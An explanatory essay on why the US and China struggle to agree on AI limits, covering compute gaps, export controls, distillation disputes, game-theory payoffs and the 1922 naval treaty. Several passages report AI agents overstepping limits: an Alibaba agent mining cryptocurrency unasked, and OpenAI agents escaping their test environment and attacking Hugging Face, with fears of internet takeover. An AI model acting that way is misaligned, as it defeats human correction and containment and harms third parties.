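# Why the United States and China struggle to bind each other on AI: distrust, commitment and confidence-building

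## What could the two governments agree on, and what does each stand to lose?

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most advanced artificial intelligence, and their governments have discussed its dangers on and off since 2023. In November of that year they agreed to hold formal talks, and officials met in Geneva six months later. The results were modest. The most significant, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from an American national laboratory, was a November 2024 pledge by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Official talks then lapsed until Donald Trump and Xi revived the subject at their 2026 summits.

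Neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its own AI may become, though each would welcome limits on the other's. How much further they could go depends on what each stands to lose, which varies a great deal with the kind of agreement.

### How far apart they are

American companies lead in AI. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests of AI models into one index, found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Those figures run to about the end of 2025, and estimates for 2026 also vary around half a year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself conceded a gap of three to six months, as the Council on Foreign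 Relations noted in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Council also said the gap may be widening, because American firms now use AI to speed up work on their next models.

The Chinese state press describes a much smaller gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That need not contradict the estimates in months, because a difference of a few percent can represent half a year of work. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025) scored 145, about 6 percent below the 154 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), but OpenAI's o3 had already reached 147 in April 2025.

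Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters and anyone can download, run and alter it. This matters most in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber skills. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models of 2025. CAISI (2026) likewise found that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber skills of an American model from February.

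In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, went further and said that the assumption that Chinese models stay safely six months behind "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Its main evidence was a newer Zhipu model, which an American developer had found could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But five months is within the range that the British testers had already measured. The lag in this case is about the same as before, but a model five months behind the best can now do more harm.

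The gap in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is far wider. The Economist's *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) put China's compute at one-seventh of America's. Estimates based on customs and production records are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts by owner rather than location, found that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

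Smuggling makes all of these numbers uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. If the estimate for the other two thirds is about right, China's total could be from 1.6 million to 2.9 million. Anyone who hopes to cap compute by treaty would have to start with that uncertainty.

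These gaps have led to one Chinese grievance and two American ones. Beijing regards export controls, mainly American limits on selling AI chips and chip-making tools to China, as an attempt to hold it back. Washington complains that smugglers evade these controls, and it also objects to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese labs of systematically distilling American models, and China's commerce ministry replied that this was standard industry behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation. If that is right, Chinese labs depend in part on American ones to advance, and an American slowdown would slow them too.

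### Dangers that both governments face

Terrorists and criminals are the easiest danger to agree on, since neither government gains when they succeed. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview the Brookings Institution published before the May 2026 Beijing summit, Hass and Chan list cyberattacks, sabotage of infrastructure and biological weapons. They explain that one country's precautions are not enough because an attacker will look for the least restrictive model in either country. A case from South Korea gives some idea of how this works. Intruders broke into several of the country's largest banks within days in September and October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese-made open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

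Both countries have had AI accidents. The Economist recounts that a coding agent at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, mined cryptocurrency without being asked to, and that thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment. By its account, neither incident did great damage, but they worry officials because they suggest that people might be unable to correct or switch off stronger systems. Some in China now share this once-Western concern. After the OpenAI episode, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control", and Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not go on improving themselves without human involvement. Meanwhile, Chinese labs pursue superintelligence as eagerly as American ones.

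Military escalation differs from the other dangers because the two governments create it themselves. Hass and Chan describe the pressure on each side to put AI into its forces quickly, even if that somewhat weakens safety and human oversight. A system might misread an exercise as an attack, or act faster than commanders can follow. Reducing this danger would mean limiting military uses of AI that both armed forces want, whereas keeping bomb-makers and virus-builders from using chatbots would not.

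### A ladder of possible agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that a deal between Trump and Xi would be "like a one-page document". A modest agreement could plausibly be that short, but it is hard to believe an ambitious one could be. In increasing order of ambition, the two governments could agree to talk, to warn each other of incidents, to set rules on how AI is used, to adopt shared testing practices, or to limit AI development.

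In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, prints the two official texts together. The main difference is that the White House text calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and the Chinese text does not.

Even holding talks carries risks for both governments. American veterans of the earlier talks complain that Chinese delegates recited prepared points and lacked authority to negotiate, and American officials allege that China sends spies to unofficial meetings. Washington therefore risks wasting time and giving away some information. Beijing is warier still, and has long avoided bilateral negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that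 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Chinese officials have often asked for looser export controls as a condition for talks. A government adviser told The Economist that they may now drop this demand, since Chinese labs have released several strong models since April.

**Warning of incidents.** Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and exchanges of information, lower the risk of misreading but don't limit capabilities. The two governments agreed on one such measure, a channel for AI incidents, in September 2026. In a crisis, it could help each side work out who was behind an attack before it retaliates.

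A government that reports an accident makes the embarrassing admission that it lost control of something, and it may reveal what its best models can do. Hass and Chan also propose a regular exchange about attempted misuse, with examples of prompts, outputs and types of attacker. In that exchange, American labs would describe their models' weak points to a rival, and China would give evidence to members of Congress who already want American companies to stop using Chinese models.

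**Rules on use** restrict what each side does with AI but leave it free to build what it likes. The 2024 nuclear pledge is one example. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader one after the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

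Both governments would lose little under the nuclear rule, because neither leader seems to have a reason to hand that decision to a machine. The wider rule could slow both armed forces, for instance in shooting down missiles or steering swarms of drones. Its effect depends heavily on what "involved" means, since a loose definition would cover an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds.

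A rule against AI models helping people make biological weapons would affect the two countries unevenly. American labs mostly run their best models on their own servers, where they can refuse a request or close an account. Developers of open-weight models can't do this, and users can remove the models' safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them from Zhipu's model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. A strict rule would therefore make it harder for China to keep giving its models away, which the committee regards as a deliberate strategy to spread dependence on Chinese technology. It would also restrict the American open-weight models that the committee wants to compete with China's.

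**Shared testing practice.** Allies already test AI models together. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, before the planned release of its weights. They found it well below the newest frontier systems at cyber tasks such as developing exploits (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Washington and Beijing could begin with less, for example by agreeing on what counts as a dangerous result and comparing methods.

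Even sharing tests gives away some information. A good test for bioweapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge, and a list of hacking tasks that models fail shows developers what to train them on. Deeper cooperation, with outsiders examining unreleased models, would reveal more. Chatham House, the British policy institute, argues that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. But American companies have at least as much to hide. Foreign testers have already downloaded open-weight Chinese models, which requires no one's permission, while Chinese testers cannot download the weights of the leading American models.

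The most ambitious agreements would set **limits on development**, such as a ceiling on compute or a halt to systems that improve themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in September 2026. Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media called it a ploy to delay China. In November, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Coordination could mean any level of agreement, so Xi's appeal does not show that China would accept a ceiling.

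Such a limit would put the United States' lead at risk. Chatham House sees no incentive for Washington to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. China, with a seventh of the United States' compute, would risk committing itself by treaty to second place. Both would also need verification, or ways to check that the other is keeping the agreement. For a limit of this kind, that means letting each other inspect data centres and training runs. Hass and Chan judged that neither side was likely to accept binding limits on its own military AI capabilities.

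### Restrain or race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces the top of the ladder to two options. A government can restrain (hold back on some dangerous AI activity) or race (press on with it). The payoffs below, which depend on both governments' choices, are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
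|---|---|---|
| **This side restrains** | C = 6 | S = 0 |
| **This side races** | T = 8 | R = 3 |

Each side's payoff is C (6) if both restrain, R (3) if both race, T (8) if it races alone and S (0) if it restrains alone. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, with 8 rather than 6 if the rival restrains and 3 rather than 0 if it races. Two governments that reason this way both race and get 3 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 6 each. Theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, says restraint depends on confidence that the other side is constrained too. That confidence matters here because a side that restrains alone gets 0.

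The shared dangers can change these payoffs. Suppose that racing alone carries a serious chance of losing control of the result, so that T, the payoff from racing alone, falls from 8 to 5. Each government then does best by showing restraint if the other does, and would break the agreement only if it expected the other to do so. Much of the argument over AI treaties is about whether T is above or below C, the payoff from mutual restraint, and nobody can measure T. Trump's remark about winning implies a very high T, while Xue Lan's warning about models that improve themselves implies a lower one.

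This table hardly applies to the lower rungs, because the two governments could agree on an incident channel, such as a hotline, and still compete over chips. The numbers may also differ between Washington and Beijing. The side with seven times the compute may expect to come out ahead if both race. It would then put R well above 3 and have less to gain from any bargain.

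## Why does each side want to bind the other and stay free itself?

In that table, each government gets its highest payoff, T, when it races and its rival restrains. Neither can get this by treaty, because a treaty that gave one side 8 would give the other 0, and the other could get 3 by refusing to sign and racing instead. But each can push for terms that bring the result closer to its own T. The mutual-constraint dilemma is that each side wants limits that bind its rival but not itself, so each tends to refuse the terms that the other would accept.

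The mutual-constraint dilemma arises while governments are still deciding what an agreement should say, before the prisoner's dilemma over whether they would keep it. Suppose one draft is worth 7 to the United States and 2 to China, and another is worth 2 to the United States and 7 to China. Each government rejects the draft worth 2 to it, because it would do better by racing. A third draft, worth 6 to each, would be better for both than racing, but either may hold out for something nearer 7. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that long-lasting agreements make this worse, because a government that must live with the terms for decades has more to gain from haggling over them.

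If Washington's R were 7 rather than 3, Washington would see even the draft worth 6 to each side as a loss. Much of what American leaders said in September 2026 amounts to claiming that their R is high.

### The American position

When a reporter in Ireland asked Trump on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) that he accepted that there should be some regulation but named no rules, and that he blamed unspecified "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". He also said that winning would help deal with the risks.

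Nine days later Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, hours before he met Xi at the White House, he posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". The only guardrail he mentioned was the Department of Justice. In the same week, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, sees a mismatch between this private diplomacy and Trump's statements. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because a notification system leaves American developers free to build what they like, and Trump could support one without contradicting his statements.

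Others in Washington held similar views. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, defended minimal regulation that same weekend, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the country lose its advantage over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted labs to be accountable for what they create, but he also stressed staying ahead.

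This position rests partly on a belief about whether the AI race has an end. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that the Biden administration saw a race that the United States could lead but might never finish. On that view, it makes sense to manage shared dangers along the way. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan is subtitled "Winning the Race", which implies a finish line. If the race has one and the winner gets nearly everything, slowing down shortly before the end would be about the worst mistake a country could make.

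A more careful version of the argument is that a lead offers protection. A country that is well ahead can spend longer on testing and use its stronger models to defend against attacks by weaker ones. Its rival may also be more willing to talk. Anthropic, the American AI company, has argued that a large lead by 2028 would "augment efforts to engage with AI experts in China" on safety.

A lead protects a country from its rival's AI but does little to protect it from its own. The agents that escaped their testing environment in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, one of the companies furthest ahead. A lab that uses the months it is ahead for more testing also shortens its lead, so the United States can move carefully and keep a long lead only if China is slow.

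### The Chinese position

Xi's preferred phrase is that AI should always be "under human control". He used it in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where safety was one of the four themes of his speech, and again beside Trump in September. The phrase sounds more cautious than anything Trump has said, but it doesn't limit how capable AI can become, since a government can say its AI is under human control at any level of capability.

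In July Xi also objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to placing one country's security above others'. Thorbecke traces Beijing's suspicion of safety talks to its experience of blacklists and export controls, which Washington has justified on security grounds.

That same month, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than depend on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that some in Washington regard the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an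 American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. China would lose little if the world adopted the organisation's approach, because the country with the most AI to share would give up the most.

The fullest recent statement of China's fears came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main intelligence agency. His essay appeared on 13 September, the day Trump spoke in Ireland, in a journal published by China's internet regulator. In Cowhig's (2026) English translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and repeats Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative" in both developing and governing it. He says innovation should be the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

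Chen worries most about politics. He warns that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes and social media bots to spread rumours and deepen divisions, and so threaten the political system. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian-language *Head of Chinese Intelligence Warns of AI Risks*, also highlights Chen's warning that countries that lead in AI may cite national security to control technology, "monopolise" industry standards and build closed systems. Chen adds that "certain countries" could now mass-produce cyber weapons with American models.

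Chen's remedies are nearly all domestic. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Chen also promised more international cooperation, especially with developing countries, but he did not mention talks with the United States, as The Economist observed in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

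Chen and Trump disagree about domestic regulation, where China has gone much further, with laws on AI and requirements for public chatbots. But each man thinks the main danger lies in the other country, and sees his own country's progress in AI as a large part of the answer. China's domestic rules do not commit it to restraint towards its rival, because Beijing can loosen them whenever it likes. Chinese companies' safety work is also patchy. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety tests alongside any release in the past year.

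Bargaining theory suggests a further reason for China's reluctance to negotiate where it lags. Treaties tend to reflect the parties' relative strength when they sign, so a country that expects to catch up can get better terms by waiting. A leading country that expects its lead to shrink should want to sign soon. The United States is in no hurry, which suggests that its leaders expect the lead to last or grow. The two governments can't both gain on each other, but if each expects to be relatively stronger in two years, both will prefer to wait.

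Some Chinese commentators are keener on talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence forum in Beijing that the two countries should build up dialogue on AI because the need for it was growing. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, also favours dialogue but criticises both governments. She writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and controls, and that Beijing has not publicly set out what it wants from the talks.

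### Amodei's slowdown and its reception

On 12 September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a way for the United States to slow down and stay ahead. He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

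Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said none of this meant halting model training or giving up the American lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google all said they supported a coordinated slowdown.

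In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds that Amodei wanted action against smuggling and against remote use of data centres outside China. He expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026). He also wrote that slowing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

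Some arithmetic shows why he joined the two requests. Amodei hoped that a slowdown would buy "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The American lead is about seven months. If American labs alone put off reaching that level by 12 months, Chinese labs would get there first, by five months. A lead of seven months can therefore pay for at most seven months of delay, and any further time has to come from slowing China, either by agreement or by cutting off its chips. (This assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their pace, which they might not if they rely heavily on distillation.)

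Chinese officials and state media focused their criticism on the chips. The foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back. He also suspected a commercial motive.

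The plan isn't strictly contradictory, because the chip limits would let American labs slow down without being overtaken. But Xiang identified a real problem with it as an offer. China would be helping to preserve a gap that Amodei openly wanted to widen, and the chip limits would apply even if it refused. In the table's terms, the plan gives the United States something close to C or better and China something between C and S.

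Other Chinese experts made a weaker argument. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports their view that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to are both really trying to contain China. Both camps do want to stay ahead, but only the first would limit American labs, and that difference should matter to Beijing if it worries about American AI.

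Some of Amodei's Western critics thought he was being too generous to Beijing, as in Leavy's (2026) *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. People who doubt that the chip limits would work expect Chinese labs to catch up while American ones slow down, whereas those who think the limits would work expect China to fall further behind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

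### Four ways to limit compute

A neutral formula might get around this suspicion. Compute is the obvious thing to try it on, because chips are easier to count than ideas. Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10, matching the estimated ratio of seven to one.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement (today) | 70 | 10 | 7:1 |
| Freeze | 70 | 10 | 7:1 |
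| Equal cap of 20 | 20 | 10, rising to 20 | 2:1, then 1:1 |
| Both cut by half | 35 | 5 | 7:1 |
| Ban on one use | 70 | 10 | 7:1 |

A **freeze** keeps the American lead in place and prevents China from catching up for as long as it lasts, though it looks fair because neither country has to give up any chips. Both countries give up growth, and the one that would have grown faster loses more. The two governments are unlikely to agree on which country that is.

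An equal cap of 20 units would make the United States shut down 50 of its 70 units, or 71 percent, while China could double. A higher cap would still favor China. At 70 units, the United States would have to stop growing, while China could grow sevenfold.

Under a **proportional cut**, each country gives up the same share of its compute, but which side this favours depends on how much compute the important projects need. Suppose that training one of the best models takes 8 units. China could train one before the cut but not after it, when it has only 5 units, while the United States could still train four at once. If instead the only dangerous projects need 40 units, the same cut takes away an option that only the United States had.

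A **ban on one use** doesn't change either side's total, but it places a greater restriction on whichever side does more of the banned activity. If American labs devote 20 units to AI systems that do AI research and Chinese labs devote one, a ban on such research mostly limits the Americans. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would mainly restrict China.

A formula for limiting chips can't be neutral, because it needs a starting point. A freeze or a proportional cut starts from what each country has now, which favors the one that is ahead, while an equal cap sets the same limit for both, which favors the one that is behind. Current holdings are also open to dispute, since nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China, and any cut would miss the uncounted ones. A government that expected a proportional cut would also have a reason to buy more chips first.

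Agreement is still possible. Countries can accept a formula that favours the other side if they get something else in return or fear the race enough.

### The battleship ratio of 1922

Japan did both in the Washington Naval Treaty. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit their battleships. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3, or 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. The American negotiators based the ratio on existing strength, counting ships under construction, so it started from roughly the same point as a freeze would have.

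Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American figure rather than 60. Japanese planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need about 1.5 times the defender's strength. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 percent and 1.67 times at 60 percent, so they thought the extra 10 percentage points might decide whether Japan could defend itself.

Japan accepted 60 percent, partly because it could not afford a race against American industry. It also won a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. The American negotiators had an unusual advantage because their codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables and knew it would settle for less than it was asking.

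The limits on battleships held for more than a decade. Competition moved to cruisers, since the treaty limited their size but not their number, and the powers needed another treaty in 1930 to address this. Many Japanese officers had always resented the ratio, and their influence grew. In 1934 Japan rejected the ratio it had once accepted and demanded an equal upper limit for all. The others refused, Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

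The treaty is evidence that a country will accept an unequal limit when an arms race looks worse and it gets something in return. AI is a harder case, because a freeze at 7:1 would be about four times as lopsided as 5:3, and China today is far better placed to keep competing than Japan was in 1922. Limiting battleships also saved money and did little harm to the civilian economy because they were purely weapons, whereas limiting AI would hold back industry and science as well.

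### Military and intelligence uses

Each government often wants for itself the uses of AI that it would most like to deny the other. Werbach lists as examples finding "zero-day" attacks (which exploit flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about), recruiting spies with highly persuasive AI, and sabotaging an enemy's AI systems. He doubts that either country will give up these abilities.

In most civilian uses, one country's gain needn't hurt the other. If a Chinese lab finds a new drug, Americans may take it too. But if one side gets better at breaking into the other's networks, the other is worse off by about as much. This keeps T high, and it keeps S low because a country that holds back alone may be unable to defend itself.

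Secrecy adds to the difficulty. A government can't easily trade away a hacking tool, because describing it would reveal which flaw the rival needs to fix. It can offer to give up unnamed tools, but the rival can't judge what that promise is worth.

Military AI is also hard to separate from other AI. Anthropic alleged in September that users from China's armed forces and defence companies had entered surveillance data and weapons plans into Claude, its general-purpose model. If that is true, Chinese weapons work already relies in part on an American civilian product. A limit that covered only special military systems would miss this use, while one that covered general-purpose models would also restrict software that ordinary businesses in both countries use.

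### When both fear someone else

The payoffs are different when the threat is terrorism. Racing alone would then mean that one country's models help people make viruses while its rival's do not. A country gains nothing from that, so T falls below C. Restraint may even be the best choice whatever the other side does, since an American model without safeguards endangers Americans too. Xiao considers misuse by non-state groups "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation" and would begin with cyberattacks and biology. In September, Amodei similarly proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start by banning the use of AI to make biological weapons.

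Xiao also suggests identifying protected kinds of critical infrastructure and drawing up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. If those lists applied to governments as well as criminals, they would limit the two countries' own hackers. The dilemma would then return, because each side would want a list that covered the other's methods but not its own.

Even a rule aimed purely at terrorists can burden one country more than the other, and people disagree about which kind of AI is safer. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. He concluded that open models make companies safer. Anthropic and OpenAI favour extensive testing and verification, which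 Roytburg points out are easiest for a few rich companies to meet. Both governments could sincerely want to stop terrorists and still argue over whose companies should bear the burden.

That argument should be easier to settle than one over compute, because neither government has to fear the other using the rule to overpower it. Xiao thinks the least sensitive subjects may be the effects of AI on children, jobs and education. Neither country gains much there from the other's failures, but agreement would also do little to slow the race.

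## Can Washington restrict China's chips and still obtain its restraint?

A country that can't get its rival to accept a limit may be able to impose one. The United States has tried to do this with export controls since October 2022. China never consented to the controls, and they don't restrict American labs, so they are the closest either government has come to binding only its rival.

The controls change R, the game's payoff when both sides race. Suppose R starts at 3 for each country, and the controls raise it to 5 for the United States and lower it to 2 for China. Mutual restraint is still worth 6 to each, so the gain from it would rise from 3 to 4 for China and fall from 3 to 1 for the United States, giving Beijing more reason to sign than before and Washington less.

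### What Washington barred and reopened

The first controls stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, and also covered tools for making such chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, called the controls a landmark in US-China relations.

US export controls set limits on a chip's performance, and companies found ways around them. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials put too much weight on the speed at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could lower, and underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for China, and Washington barred those too in October 2023. In December 2024 it blacklisted another 140 companies and organisations in China and three other Asian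 countries, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

Washington then began reversing its own policies. A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip controls to most of the world and added controls on the weights of advanced models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. By then it had also blocked sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip made for China, but it allowed them again in July 2025.

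The biggest reopening came on 15 January 2026 and concerned the H200, a much stronger chip. Officials had presumed they would refuse a licence to sell it to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait for their orders, and may send China no more than half as many chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the existing bans on military users still apply.

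None of these conditions concerns AI safety. A Chinese lab can qualify without testing its models for dangerous abilities or reporting an accident, so Washington eased a control that Beijing had complained about and asked for no restraint in return. China has also bought few of the chips. Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported.

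### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company barred from buying a chip can still rent time on one in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called this a "path of least resistance" around the controls. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to close that path.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that suppliers need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies headquartered in China, if the computing power involved exceeds 12 million units on the government's scale. An Nvidia H200 chip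 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, far fewer than a leading lab uses to train a new model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that dealers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Data centres may still run recommendation systems for Chinese shopping and social media companies. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

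China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The summit still went ahead. Trump and Xi hugged at the airport, but Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described chips as one of the large disputes they left unsettled.

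### The quarrel over distillation

Chip controls make it more expensive to train a model from scratch. Distillation takes much less compute, so it avoids part of that expense, but it requires access to a stronger model.

Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The dispute intensified that summer when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence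 advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

China replies that distillation is a standard technique, which is true. American labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and no law forbids the method. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts and broken terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

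Sources in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed American official calls it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. If the official is right, tighter chip controls will do less than their supporters hope unless American labs also get better at spotting the accounts used for distillation.

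In October, Washington went beyond accusations and ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry objected and said Chinese AI was safe and reliable, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### China's own controls

Beijing objects to export controls in principle but uses them itself. Its most effective ones cover rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, whose processing China dominates. It announced sweeping new controls on them on 9 October 2025, ten days after Washington introduced its Affiliates Rule, which extended blacklist restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. In November each government suspended its measure for a year. China also agreed to issue general licences for American buyers of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony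 and graphite, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

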